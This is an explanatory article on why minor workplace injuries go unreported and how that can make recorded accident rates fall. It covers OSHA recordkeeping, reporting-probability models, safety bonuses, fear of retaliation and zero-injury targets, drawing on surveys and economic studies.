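# Underreporting of minor incidents and falling accident rates

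## What is an accident rate, and who counts the accidents?

An accident rate is the number of accidents in a workplace, company or industry divided by the amount of work done there, usually measured in hours. Governments publish these rates for whole economies, and companies use them to compare years or sites. In the United States, the usual figure covers the injuries and illnesses that employers must record under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Employers count their own accidents, and they can count only the ones they hear about. Companies that build AI systems and report their own incidents face the same difficulty.

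A recorded rate therefore depends on two quantities. Call the true rate of injuries λ, and call the share of injuries that end up in the record p, the reporting probability. The recorded rate r is their product:

r = λ × p

Suppose workers at a plant suffer 10 injuries in a year and 6 are reported. The next year only 3 are reported, so the reported injury rate halves. The plant may have become safer, with 5 injuries and 60% of them reported as before. It may instead have had 10 injuries again, with only 30% reported, in which case it is no safer. Both could also have changed, with 6 injuries and half of them reported.

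Statisticians who work on underreported counts multiply the average number of events by the probability that each is recorded. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which events occur at random with mean λ and each enters the record with probability p, so the recorded count has mean λp. The counts alone cannot distinguish many events that are rarely reported from few events that are regularly reported, because a model with p = 1, which treats the record as complete, always fits the data just as well.

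### Recordable injuries and the recordable rate

Employers do not have to log every injury. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the general test, under which a work-related injury or illness is recordable if it results in medical treatment beyond first aid, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted work or transfer to another job. Deaths are recordable too. First aid means simple care, such as cleaning and covering a wound. If a worker cuts a hand on sheet metal and a clinic closes the cut with adhesive strips, OSHA's rules treat that as first aid and the employer need not log it. Stitches would count as medical treatment, so the employer would have to log the case.

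Recordable cases include lost-time cases, in which the worker misses at least one day, and restricted-work cases, in which the worker comes in but does only limited duties. Safety managers often count these together with job transfers as DART cases, short for "days away, restricted or transferred" (Wilbanks, 2019). If a worker gets four stitches and goes straight back to the normal job, the injury is recordable but is not a DART case. If the supervisor instead assigns the worker a week of paperwork, the injury becomes a DART case, though still not a lost-time one.

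The recordable rate turns the log into a number that people can compare across workplaces of different sizes:

recordable rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is roughly the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A company with 6 recordable cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 6 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.0, or three cases per 100 full-time workers a year. If one of the six had gone unrecorded, the rate would be 2.5. Wilbanks cites an average of 3.6 for US construction in 2014. Rates in the national employer survey have generally fallen since the early 1990s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health*.

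Chance also affects the recorded rate, and for most companies the effect is large. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours should report a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 5.66 rather than a rate of 1.00. They compare a firm with 7 cases in 980,000 hours (a rate of about 1.4) to one with 24 cases in 6 million hours (0.8) and find no statistically meaningful difference. They also calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work to measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.1. A small firm's recorded rate can therefore halve from one year to the next even when λ and p have not changed.

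### From the cut hand to the national survey

The worker decides first, and can tell the supervisor, wrap the hand in a rag and carry on, or see a personal doctor after the shift. In *OSHA, Well Past Its Infancy, but Still Learning How to Count Injuries*, the physician Rosenman points out that workers generally find it easier to get treatment through their regular health insurance. If this worker does so and tells no one at work, the employer may never learn of the injury, even if it needed stitches.

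A supervisor who hears about the cut can give first aid or send the worker to a clinic, and may or may not report the injury to whoever keeps the records. At the clinic, a nurse or doctor decides how to close the wound and whether to restrict the worker's tasks. These medical decisions also determine whether the case is recordable. Some large employers run the clinic themselves. OSHA conducted a special program of recordkeeping inspections between 2009 and 2012 and found violations at about half of the employers. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) lists company medical-management policies among the reasons for the poor records.

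Then someone at the company has to decide whether the injury is work-related and meets the test and, if so, enter it on OSHA Form 300, the log. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an employer may have an insurer, an accountant or a safety consultant do this but remains responsible for the accuracy of the forms. At the end of each year, a company executive must certify a reasonable belief that the annual summary, Form 300A, is correct and complete. The executive bases that belief on knowledge of the recording process, and can sign in good faith even if the log omits injuries that nobody reported.

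*Retention and updating* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to keep the log for five years, add recordable injuries they discover late and correct entries when the outcome of a case changes. If the cut gets infected a week later and the worker stays home, the first-aid case becomes recordable, and someone has to notice the change. But Reilly and colleagues cite a survey of four states in which fewer than half of the employers required to keep a log did so.

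The last step is the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's statistical agency, runs every year. The bureau samples employers in each industry, asks them for their cases, and weights each case to estimate the national total. One missing hand injury at a sampled plant therefore removes several from that total. Rosenman explains that the survey leaves out the self-employed, private household workers, federal employees and workers on farms with 10 or fewer employees. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that estimate the survey misses 20% to 70% of cases, based on comparisons with workers' compensation claims, the insurance claims that injured workers file.

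The reporting probability p is therefore the product of the probabilities that each person in the chain passes an injury on. If the worker, the supervisor and the record keeper each pass on 90% of the recordable injuries that reach them, about 73% arrive in the log (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If workers begin to report only 45%, the recorded rate halves, even though supervisors and record keepers still pass on 90%.

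The stage at which cases drop out of the count probably depends on their severity. The federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health interviewed people who had gone to emergency departments with work injuries in 2012 and 2013. Rosenman reports that employers were unaware of only 3% to 4% of the injuries. For such injuries, most of the loss would have to occur after the employer learns of the injury and before the survey counts it. The evidence is thin, since the researchers interviewed only 20% to 25% of the injured workers. It also leaves out people who never went to an emergency department, who might include a worker who gets four stitches at an ordinary clinic.

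### Why a death is harder to leave out

Until 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also relied on employers to count deaths, with poor results. In 1987 a National Research Council panel found estimates of annual work deaths ranging from 3,740 to 11,700. The bureau then started a separate census of fatal injuries that draws on death certificates, police reports, newspaper clippings and other sources. According to Rosenman, the number of traumatic deaths it identified immediately doubled.

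The census now works by cross-checking. State agencies collect an average of about four documents from different sources for each death, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*. For 2024, the bureau's *Sources of data on fatal work injuries* lists 4,867 death certificates, 3,682 reports from coroners, medical examiners and autopsies, 2,403 news reports and 801 police reports, among other documents. A death that an employer didn't report could therefore still be identified from other sources. The employer would also be breaking a rule that requires it to notify OSHA within eight hours.

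No one outside the company has to record a worker's cut hand, except perhaps the clinic, and the clinic's chart does not go to the survey. The cut may leave no visible trace after a month. Whether it was recordable can depend on a judgment about stitches, so the person keeping the company's records may not feel that leaving it out is hiding anything.

Severe injuries can also go unrecorded. Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report every amputation, loss of an eye and inpatient hospitalization within 24 hours. Reilly and colleagues compared employers' reports in Michigan with hospital records for 2016 to 2018 and found that employers had reported 43.6% of the hospitalized workers. The agency still depended on employers to tell it about injuries as serious as fractured skulls and crushed hands. The count of deaths is more reliable mostly because so many other people keep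 records of them.

This matters for the rate because the recordable rate gives every case the same weight. Hallowell and colleagues note that a four-stitch cut to the finger counts exactly as much as a fatality. If minor and serious injuries have different reporting probabilities, the recorded rate is really a sum:

r = (λ minor × p minor) + (λ serious × p serious)

A company might log all of its 90 minor and 10 serious injuries in one year. If the same number occur the next year but half of the minor ones go unlogged, the recorded total falls from 100 to 55. The company can then report a 45% improvement, even though just as many people were seriously hurt.

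### Who uses the rate

Hallowell and colleagues found that companies use the recordable rate to compare themselves with peers, evaluate managers and decide whether a safety initiative has worked. Some also tie pay to it. *Sustainability-Linked Compensation*, from the oil and gas producer Ovintiv, gives a 2024 scorecard target of 0.18 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours. That allows one case in about 1.1 million hours, roughly what 550 people work in a year. The scorecard has a separate target for the severity of injuries, which partly answers the objection about four-stitch cuts. However, the severity figure is an average over recordable injuries, so it depends on the same log.

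Customers use injury rates to choose contractors. In a survey of safety professionals in the steel industry, Wilbanks found that more than 75% considered a contractor's injury history very or extremely important. The contractors supply most of these figures themselves, and more than half of the respondents believed that the figures were audited on site less than 10% of the time or never. In one case Wilbanks describes, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric hired Cleveland Wrecking to demolish a power plant, and one of the company's employees died on the job. An independent investigation later found that Cleveland Wrecking had not faithfully disclosed its injury history, which was worse than that of any of the four competing bidders. Even with honest reporting, a single injury can greatly change a small firm's rate. If one of a contractor's 10 employees needs stitches in a hand,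 the contractor's rate rises from zero to 10.0, nearly three times the construction average that Wilbanks cites.

Insurers mostly use a related number, the experience modification rate, which compares a company's workers' compensation claims over three years with what the insurance industry would have predicted. Because the rate is based on claims rather than the OSHA log, people outside the company calculate it, but it still misses injuries that produce no claim. Wilbanks notes that frequent small claims raise the rate more than rare severe ones do. To encourage companies to submit every claim, many states discount claims for medical costs alone by 70%.

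Regulators use the rates to decide where to send inspectors. Under OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), a program for workplaces outside construction with 20 or more employees, the agency draws up lists from the Form 300A data that employers submit. It uses the DART rate, which leaves out cases such as a cut that needs stitches but doesn't keep the worker from their normal job. One list covers workplaces with high rates in 2023. Another covers those whose rates were at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and rose each year from 2021 to 2023. An employer that records its cases carefully is more likely to land on either list than an equally dangerous one that does not. OSHA partly allows for this by also inspecting random samples of workplaces with low rates, to check whether their data are accurate, and of workplaces that failed to submit any data.

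## Why would anyone leave a minor injury unreported?

A worker who cuts a hand on sheet metal has good reasons to tell the supervisor. The employer's insurance pays for the stitches, workers' compensation may replace part of any lost wages, and someone may file down the edge before it cuts the next person. But the worker may also lose a bonus, get a warning for carelessness, have to take a drug test or spend an hour on forms. A worker who weighs these things up reports the injury when

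expected benefit of reporting > expected cost of reporting

Workers gain more from reporting a serious injury than a minor one, but most of the drawbacks of reporting are the same for both. Suppose a report costs a worker $700 in lost bonus, time and trouble, however bad the injury is. A worker with a cut that costs $400 to treat would do better to pay the bill and not report it. A worker with a broken wrist, who faces $8,000 in bills and lost wages, would report it. If the employer raised the bonus by $500, workers would also stop reporting injuries worth between $700 and $1,200 to report, but they would still report the broken wrist. Minor injuries are also easier to hide, since few people can keep lifting boxes with a broken wrist.

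### What a report can cost a worker

The economists Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, built a formal version of this choice around the fear of losing one's job. In their model, a worker who reports an accident of severity α receives compensation γ(α), which rises with severity. However, the employer becomes more likely to pick that worker if it has to lay people off, so the job is worth less to the worker than before (V_A instead of V_E). The worker reports only if

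γ(α) ≥ V_E − V_A

The right-hand side is the same for a bruise and a fracture, so workers report only accidents above some threshold of severity. If accidents happen with probability φ and a share F of them fall below the threshold, the recorded rate is φ × (1 − F). This is λ × p again, except that p now depends on what workers stand to lose. In a recession, a worker who loses a job takes longer to find another, so the threshold rises and the recorded rate falls, even if φ stays the same. Boone and van Ours point out that this can happen without employers punishing anyone, as long as workers believe they might.

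The belief that reporting an injury can put a worker's job at risk has some basis, at least in Austria. Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011), in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, followed about 205,000 male blue-collar workers at larger manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2006. The average worker had a 0.75% chance of losing his job in a given month. For workers who had reported an accident in the past 12 months, the risk was 0.15 percentage points higher, or about 1.8 points over a year. If a layoff would cost a worker $20,000, the extra risk amounts to an expected loss of about $360. That is probably enough to deter him from reporting a cut hand, but not a crushed one.

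The extra risk came from moderate accidents, those that led to days off work but not to a hospital stay or a disability pension. Boone and colleagues found no significant effect for severe accidents, probably because Austrian law makes it hard to dismiss workers with serious disabilities. Their data cover only reported accidents, so it is hard to tell whether employers reacted to the report or to the injury itself, since a sore back may slow a worker down whether or not the employer knows how it happened.

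Boone and colleagues also model a case in which workers report accidents to get a hazard fixed. A firm has two workers and may have to let one go. If only one of them has reported an accident, that worker goes; otherwise the choice is random. If a worker reports and isn't let go, the job becomes safer. As an invented example, suppose the job is worth $50,000 a year and unemployment $30,000, and the worker has a 50% chance of another accident, which the employer could cut to 10%. If an accident does $10,000 worth of harm, the worker gains by reporting as long as the chance of a layoff is below about 35%. If it does $30,000 worth of harm, that threshold rises to about 83%.

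In the United States, federal law forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report injuries, but many workers still worry. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices in and around Chicago and St. Louis. Of these, 64% felt they could report an injury to their supervisor without worrying about their job, 22% felt they could not, and the rest were unsure. One apprentice wrote, "There are a lot of other guys in line to replace you." Nearly half of the apprentices worked for an employer that tested injured workers for drugs, and 7% worked for one that disciplined injured workers or threatened to.

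### A bonus shared by 20 people

Employers reward safety in two main ways, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A rate-based incentive rewards workers for having few or no reported injuries, for example with $100 each for a year without a reported injury. A behavior-based incentive rewards them for actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement. A worker who reports a cut hand loses the rate-based reward but keeps the behavior-based one, and an employer could even offer a behavior-based reward for reporting the injury.

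A rate-based reward discourages reporting more strongly when a group shares it. Suppose each of 20 crew members will receive $500 if the crew gets through the year without a recordable injury. In November, one of them needs four stitches. Reporting the injury would cost that worker $500 and the other 19 a total of $9,500.

Suppose also that the treatment and a repaired machine are worth $800 to the injured worker. If only the worker's own bonus were at stake, the worker would report the injury and come out $300 ahead. But when everyone's bonus is at stake, each colleague can give the worker $20 to stay quiet. The worker then gets $380, which is more than the $300 gained by reporting, and each colleague still keeps $480. The colleagues may not need to pay anything. They can take over the heavy lifting for a week, or make it clear that they would think badly of anyone who cost them their Christmas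 money. On a crew of 50, the colleagues would have $24,500 to lose, although the worker who reported would still lose only $500.

If someone reports a cut in January and the group loses its bonus for the year, the bonus no longer gives workers a reason to hide injuries or to be careful. Until then, it may well have worked as the employer intended, with people reminding each other to wear gloves. A group bonus can lower both the number of injuries and the share that workers report, and either effect lowers the recorded rate.

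Experts whom GAO interviewed described this kind of peer pressure, and one of the carpenters in Lipscomb's survey had seen it: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." It is unclear how common this is. Apprentices on sites with rewards for workers described more reporting than others did. In *Construction Workers’ Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) surveyed 135 union plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 36 of whom had at some point not reported an injury. Five of the 36 said they had wanted a safety incentive for themselves, and only one had worried that co-workers would lose theirs. But group bonuses may be rare in construction, since only 8% of Lipscomb's apprentices were working under one.

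### What managers have to gain

Managers have different reasons from injured workers for leaving an injury unreported. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, describe companies where bonuses and promotions depended on low injury rates and where plants competed to record the fewest injuries. They cite a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report that found several of the largest US corporations had seriously and willfully underreported injuries. The companies also wanted to avoid inspections, and low injury rates have at times helped employers qualify for exemptions from routine visits.

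GAO estimated that in 2010, 38% of contract manufacturers whose customers had asked for their injury rates ran rate-based programs, compared with 13% of those whose customers had not. Managers may be passing pressure from customers on to their workers. The difference could also arise because customers ask larger firms more often, and larger firms are more likely to have such programs anyway.

The recordable rate counts every case equally, so leaving out a four-stitch cut helps a manager's bonus as much as leaving out an amputation, with much less risk of getting caught. Managers who want a lower rate therefore have reason to leave out minor injuries first.

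One way to do this is to keep the treatment within the definition of first aid. Some companies have their own medical staff, who provide splints, ice, exercises and anti-inflammatory drugs on site. This may be good care, but a manager can also ask the company nurse whether adhesive strips would do instead of stitches. If they would, the cut doesn't have to be logged. Other managers have made up their own rules. Azaroff and colleagues describe a plastics plant, cited by OSHA in 1997, where the human resources manager counted an injury only if it required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments. At a factory that made baseball caps, managers combined new injuries with old ones in a single report.

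Managers can also steer workers away from workers' compensation. Claims can raise the employer's premiums, while bills to the worker's ordinary health insurance usually do not, and a construction contractor's claims record affects its chances of winning work. Some employers therefore warn workers not to tell their doctors they were hurt on the job. A carpenter in Lipscomb's survey wrote that most foremen at one company would "push you to go to the hospital under your own insurance."

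About 15% of the apprentices knew of co-workers who had used private insurance for a work injury. Of these apprentices, 64% said their co-workers did so because employers frowned on people who filed claims or might lay them off, and 41% said private insurance was less trouble. Almost a third said their co-workers wanted to help the employer keep its premiums low.

### Barriers that stop the same people

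Azaroff and colleagues call each step between an injury and the official statistics a filter, a term they take from an Australian study. Some filters come before any decision to report. Workers have to realize that they are hurt and that the job caused it, which is easy with a cut but much harder with back pain that has worsened over a year. They then have to decide that the injury is worth mentioning to the supervisor, who has to accept that it is genuine and work-related. Fewer cases remain after each filter, and those that do are more serious on average.

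Reporting an injury is especially hard for people with insecure jobs. Temporary workers who report one may lose their next assignment or their chance of a permanent position. Workers without sick leave may not be able to afford a day off, and those without health insurance may never see the doctor who would connect their pain to the job. In a Chicago survey of 790 low-wage and immigrant workers, 30% could not take a sick or vacation day, even unpaid, without risking their jobs.

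These disadvantages multiply. If three filters each let through 90% of injuries, about 73% reach the log, as in the earlier example. If each filter lets through only 50% of insecure workers' injuries, 12.5% reach it. A company that replaced half of its secure staff with insecure workers would see its recorded rate fall by about 40%, even if the work remained just as dangerous. Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that something like this probably contributed to the fall in US injury rates during the 1990s, when precarious work was spreading.

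Subcontracting puts similar pressure on workers and contractors. Pipefitters move from one contractor to the next, and a quarter of the non-reporters in Moore's survey feared that the same contractor or another would not hire them in the future if they filed a claim. Contractors need a good injury record for their next bid.

But workers with insecure jobs do not always report less. *Workers' Compensation Claims by Temporary Help Services Workers and Traditional Employees*, published by the US Department of Labor, estimates that temporary agency workers were 15% more likely to file a claim than traditional employees. Loyalty kept some traditional employees from filing, but more often their employers had discouraged or suppressed claims. The difference is less surprising in light of Boone and van Ours's model, in which workers stay silent to protect a job they value and expect to keep, since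 temporary workers whose assignments are about to end may not have much to protect.

### Injuries that nobody meant to hide

Workers often leave injuries unreported for reasons other than fear. The most common reason in Moore's survey, given by 26 of the 36 non-reporters, was that the injury was small. Almost half accepted pain as a natural part of the job, and 13 were not sure that work had caused the problem, while eight feared losing their current job. The sample is tiny, and only 22% of the workers who received the survey returned it, but other occupations show a similar mixture of reasons. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Las Vegas hotel room cleaners in which 35% of those who had not reported work-related pain didn't know they were supposed to, while 13% had been afraid of getting fired. In a survey of emergency nurses that Azaroff and colleagues describe, some had not reported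 assaults by patients because they thought assaults were part of the job.

*Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies. Fear was among the reasons for not reporting in 12 of them, and lack of knowledge in 9. These counts show how widespread each reason is across workplaces, but not how many injuries go unreported because of it.

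Workers also judge for themselves whether an injury is too small to report, and one they dismiss may still count under OSHA's test. In a 1993 survey of Baltimore hospital cleaning and maintenance staff, 42 of the 108 workers injured in the previous year had left at least one injury unreported, often because they considered it too minor. Yet 64% of those who answered a question about treatment said the injury had needed medical care. Reasons for not reporting can also overlap, since a worker with $500 at stake may find it easier to decide that a cut is minor.

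Record keepers also make honest mistakes. They are often clerks with no training in the task, and other departments may not pass on what they know. In *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions complex definitions and employers who are unaware of the requirements. Azaroff and colleagues describe a study of 16 semiconductor sites run by companies exceptionally committed to safety records. Researchers drew 416 cases from the companies' own health and safety system and found that 101 met OSHA's criteria, but only 61 of these were in the OSHA logs. This does not look like concealment, since the companies had recorded all 101 cases in their own system.

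An outsider could not tell the semiconductor sites from the plastics plant from the log alone. The difference matters more for trends. Workers' ideas about pain and clerks' knowledge of the rules probably change slowly, so they make the recorded rate too low every year but barely affect its direction. But a manager can introduce a bonus in January and have a lower recorded rate by March.

### Compensation as a reason to report

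Money can also encourage reporting. Biddle and Roberts (2003), in *Claiming Behavior in Workers' Compensation*, found that the decision to file a claim depended most on the severity of the condition and the worker's general health, but that more generous wage benefits also had an effect. Claims Journal (2019) reported on a study of workers who could charge an injury to either workers' compensation or their ordinary health plan. Those who still had to pay the first $550 of their medical bills under the health plan were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose workers' compensation than those who had nothing left to pay. Both incentives can lead workers to report real injuries that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

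It could also lead to too many reports. One of Lipscomb's carpenters thought that some people might report injuries that never happened. In Boone and colleagues' prevention model, nobody invents accidents, but when layoffs are unlikely, workers report even accidents they know are unlikely to happen again. The employer then spends more on prevention than it is worth.

For minor injuries, though, compensation is a weak incentive. According to Azaroff and colleagues, it replaces only part of a worker's wages, starts only after a minimum number of lost workdays and usually takes several weeks to arrive. They also cite interviews with nearly 1,600 mostly unionized automobile workers who had known or suspected repetitive strain injuries from their work. Only 25% of them had filed a claim. A worker who gets four stitches and is back at the machine the next morning would have the clinic's bill paid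 but receive nothing for lost wages. A worker with good health insurance may have little reason to give up a $500 bonus just to get that bill paid.

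## Do safety bonuses, injury-free targets and fear of punishment reduce reporting?

All three probably reduce reporting, but the evidence is much stronger for fear of punishment than for bonuses, and it is weakest for injury-free targets. Workers in many occupations have told researchers that they did not report an injury because they feared the consequences. Some surveys find a strong link between bonuses and unreported injuries, while others find none. There is little direct evidence on whether an injury-free target reduces reporting without the bonuses and discipline that often accompany it.

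To show that a bonus lowers the reporting probability p, researchers have to count injuries that never reached the log, which they can usually do only by asking workers. They also have to rule out other causes of lower reporting, because companies that offer bonuses may differ from other companies in many ways.

### Injuries that workers remember and the log omits

In Lipscomb and colleagues' survey of apprentice carpenters, injury reporting was more common where workers were rewarded for avoiding injury, but less common where injured workers were disciplined. Rewards may be associated with more reporting because contractors who offer them also tend to have safety staff and a clear reporting procedure, which could increase reporting by more than the rewards reduce it.

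Kyung and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on incentives as low because of the risk of bias. The finding on discipline is also weak, since only about 70 of the apprentices worked for an employer that used or threatened it. The survey also asked about injuries over the apprentices' whole careers, and only 20% said they had left one unreported, the lowest share in any of the 20 studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed. They suspect that people looking back over a long period mainly remember their severe injuries. The apprentices may therefore have forgotten minor injuries, including some they left unreported to get a bonus.

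*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) surveyed 110 workers doing similar tasks at three industrial facilities, along with managers and health and safety staff. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year. But over 85% had had symptoms they attributed to their work, 50% had persistent problems, and 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of them. Even if everyone who reported was in that last group, only about one in six of the group had reported anything.

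The workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal, a belief that pain was a normal part of work or ageing, and managers who had done nothing about earlier reports. Some wanted to keep their usual job, which a work restriction might have taken away. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the facilities' safety incentives had an "indirect, but significant negative influence" on reporting. However, they had no similar facilities without incentives for comparison, and they acknowledged that they would need such a comparison, or data from before and after the incentives began, to establish the effect. Some of the symptoms may also have come from age or hobbies, in which case nobody had to log them.

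Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared construction firms by their safety climate, which is employees' shared sense of how much priority the company gives to safety. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a study of Korean semiconductor workers that cites their results, 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at firms with a poor climate, compared with 47% at firms with a positive one.

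Suppose two of these firms each have 100 eligible injuries. The firm with the poor climate would record 19 and the firm with the positive climate 53, so a customer comparing their rates would think the first firm almost three times as safe. If the first firm then improved its climate to match the second, its recorded rate would nearly triple unless its injuries also fell, and a manager whose bonus was tied to the rate would lose money for making the improvement.

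The difference is large, but its cause is hard to identify. A poor safety climate can include discipline, bonuses, indifferent supervisors and pressure to finish on time, and a comparison of climates cannot separate their effects. Workers may also rate the climate as poor because they have seen colleagues hide injuries.

### Bonuses for few or no injuries

In British Columbia, employers that offer bonuses for accident-free work seem far more likely to pressure injured workers not to report lost time. The Institute for Work & Health (IWH, 2021), a Canadian research organization, describes a survey of 699 residents who had had a work-related injury or disease in the previous three years. Of these, 13.0% said their employer had asked them not to report lost time or had threatened them with repercussions if they did. Of the employers said to have done this, 40.7% ran a bonus plan, compared with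 6.4% of the other employers.

These percentages are consistent with 37 of 91 employers in the first group and 39 of 608 in the second. On those counts, about half of the workers whose employer had a bonus plan (37 of 76) described this kind of pressure, compared with about 9% of those whose employer had none (54 of 623). The workers' answers about bonuses look roughly accurate, since they imply that 11% of employers had a plan, and 10.7% of employers in a separate survey of 150 said they had one.

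The bonus may still not have caused the pressure. The survey also asked 217 workers who had lost at least two days why they had not applied for wage-loss benefits, and only seven (3.2%) said colleagues had discouraged them for fear of losing a bonus. Perhaps the managers who care most about a clean record both offer bonuses and pressure injured workers. If so, abolishing the bonus might change little. The same workers also answered the questions about bonuses and pressure, and someone with a grudge against an employer might be more likely to remember threats. About a third of the workers who described pressure said the employer had nevertheless helped them file the report, so pressure does not always prevent reporting.

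Coal miners in Queensland, Australia, have described how a bonus can discourage workers from reporting an injury. Scott Leggett, who inspects a mine for hazards, told the Queensland Parliament's Transport and Resources Committee during its *Inquiry into Coal Mining Industry Safety* that some mines gave out money or gifts for 30, 60 or 90 days without a reportable injury. His own mine had recently given workers a freezer worth A$1,200. He imagined a blacksmith who breaks a finger a week before the freezer is due and thinks, "Maybe it's not really that broken."

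Leggett also showed the committee a weekly bonus table from an underground mine. The crew could earn A$100 a week for having no reportable cases that resulted from intentional behavior and A$50 for not breaking certain rules. That week they had lost A$50 because a damaged cable counted as a high-potential incident, meaning one that could have seriously hurt someone. A crew member who noticed another damaged cable the following week would have had a reason not to report it.

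The mine managers' association gave the committee similar evidence, saying that people had manipulated incidents or failed to report them to improve the statistics and their own pay. This deserves some weight, since managers had little to gain by saying it. The industry's lobby group, the Queensland Resources Council, replied that it had seen no evidence linking bonuses to safety problems, and the chief inspector of coal mines said he had no concerns about incentive schemes. Such testimony can show that a bonus tempts people to hide incidents, but not how often they do.

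Some studies have found no effect on reporting. GAO describes one by Geiger Brown, Trinkoff and colleagues (2005), who surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. Rate-based incentives made no difference to how often injuries were reported. However, the nurses were giving their impressions and may not have known about injuries their colleagues had not mentioned.

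Hinze (2002) looked instead at recorded injury rates, which were lower with behavior-based incentives but unaffected by rate-based ones. If rate-based bonuses led workers to hide many injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen, so this result is evidence against a large effect on reporting, but it doesn't rule one out. If companies with rate-based bonuses had 20% more injuries than others and workers there reported 17% fewer of them, the recorded rates would be about the same.

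Timing can help separate the two explanations. Gangwar and Goodrum (2005) found that injury rates fell at companies with incentive programs, but only briefly and only a few years after the programs began. Workers can start hiding injuries in the first month of a bonus, so a drop that comes years later looks more like the result of a change in how people worked, or of something unrelated to the program. The study combined rate-based and behavior-based programs, so it is unclear which kind the result applies to.

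All of this evidence suffers from self-selection, because companies choose whether to offer a bonus, often based on their injuries. Suppose a group of similar plants average four recordable injuries a year, but by chance a few of them have eight. Alarmed, the managers of those plants introduce a bonus. The next year their plants will probably have about four injuries again, even if the bonus does nothing. A supporter could then wrongly claim that the bonus had halved injuries, and a critic could wrongly claim that it had halved the number of reports.

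A bonus can also lower the rate by making people more careful. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), probably the best summary of what prevents accidents, reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures. It found that changes to the workplace, such as guards on machines, reduced injuries more than attempts to change workers' behavior. The review groups incentives with training, goal setting and coaching, and its results on economic incentives differ from those of earlier reviews, so it does not clearly show whether bonuses prevent injuries. But if a plant introduces a bonus, leaves its machines as they were and records half as many injuries a few months later, underreporting is a serious possibility.

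Rewards for reporting may work better than rewards for meeting injury-free targets. The mining company Anglo American told the Queensland committee that hazard reporting had improved at sites where the bonus scheme included lead indicators, which measure preventive work rather than past injuries. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with what one would expect from an incentive based on behavior. Such a scheme could also produce many trivial reports, but a manager can discard those more easily than find an injury that nobody reported.

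The evidence therefore gives reason to distrust a falling injury rate when a bonus is tied to it, but is not enough to estimate how much of the fall the bonus explains. The British Columbia survey found the largest difference but provides the weakest grounds for attributing it to the bonus itself. The studies that found no effect either relied on impressions or had no count of unreported injuries.

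### Targets of zero injuries

A company can set a target of zero injuries without attaching any money to it. *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014) describes large UK contractors that display slogans such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero" on their websites and the boards around their sites. These programs may inspire some workers to take safety more seriously, but others may lose interest because they think zero is impossible in such a dangerous industry.

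Underreporting alone can make a site much more likely to meet an injury-free target. If recordable injuries happen at random and a site averages four a year, it will have a year without any only about 2% of the time (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018). If workers report half of the injuries, the site will record zero in about 14% of years. If they report one in five, it will record zero in about 45% of years.

A target of zero injuries also creates an unusually strong reason to hide the first one. If a site's target is three, a supervisor can log three injuries and still meet it. If the target is zero, a cut needing four stitches in January means the site has missed its target for the year. As with a lost group bonus, the reason to hide injuries then disappears, unless the site counts consecutive injury-free days and restarts the count after each injury.

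Pransky and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that targets affect injury records. They interviewed managers and found that the wish to reach a goal of no reported injuries had created barriers to reporting. Managers also misunderstood which injuries they had to record. But the same facilities ran safety incentives, so the study cannot show what effect the goal would have had by itself. The mine that paid its crew A$100 for zero reportable cases also combined a target with money.

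Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, examined whether sites run by companies with a zero policy had fewer serious accidents. An article by Jason Kunz quotes their conclusion that major incidents were marginally more likely on large sites whose operators had adopted zero as part of their safety strategy. Serious accidents are a useful measure because they are harder to hide than cuts. The finding suggests that the policies were not making sites much safer, but it cannot show whether workers were reporting fewer minor injuries.

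Even the finding about serious accidents is open to dispute. Neucom, in *zero harm safety management and safety differently*, objects that Sherratt and Dainty had no evidence of how the companies managed their most serious risks. Both a company that only put "Zero Harm" on its fences and one that redesigned its scaffolding would count as having a zero policy. Companies that take on more dangerous projects may also be more likely to adopt such policies. The difference was marginal and serious accidents are rare, so a few more or fewer accidents could change the comparison a lot.

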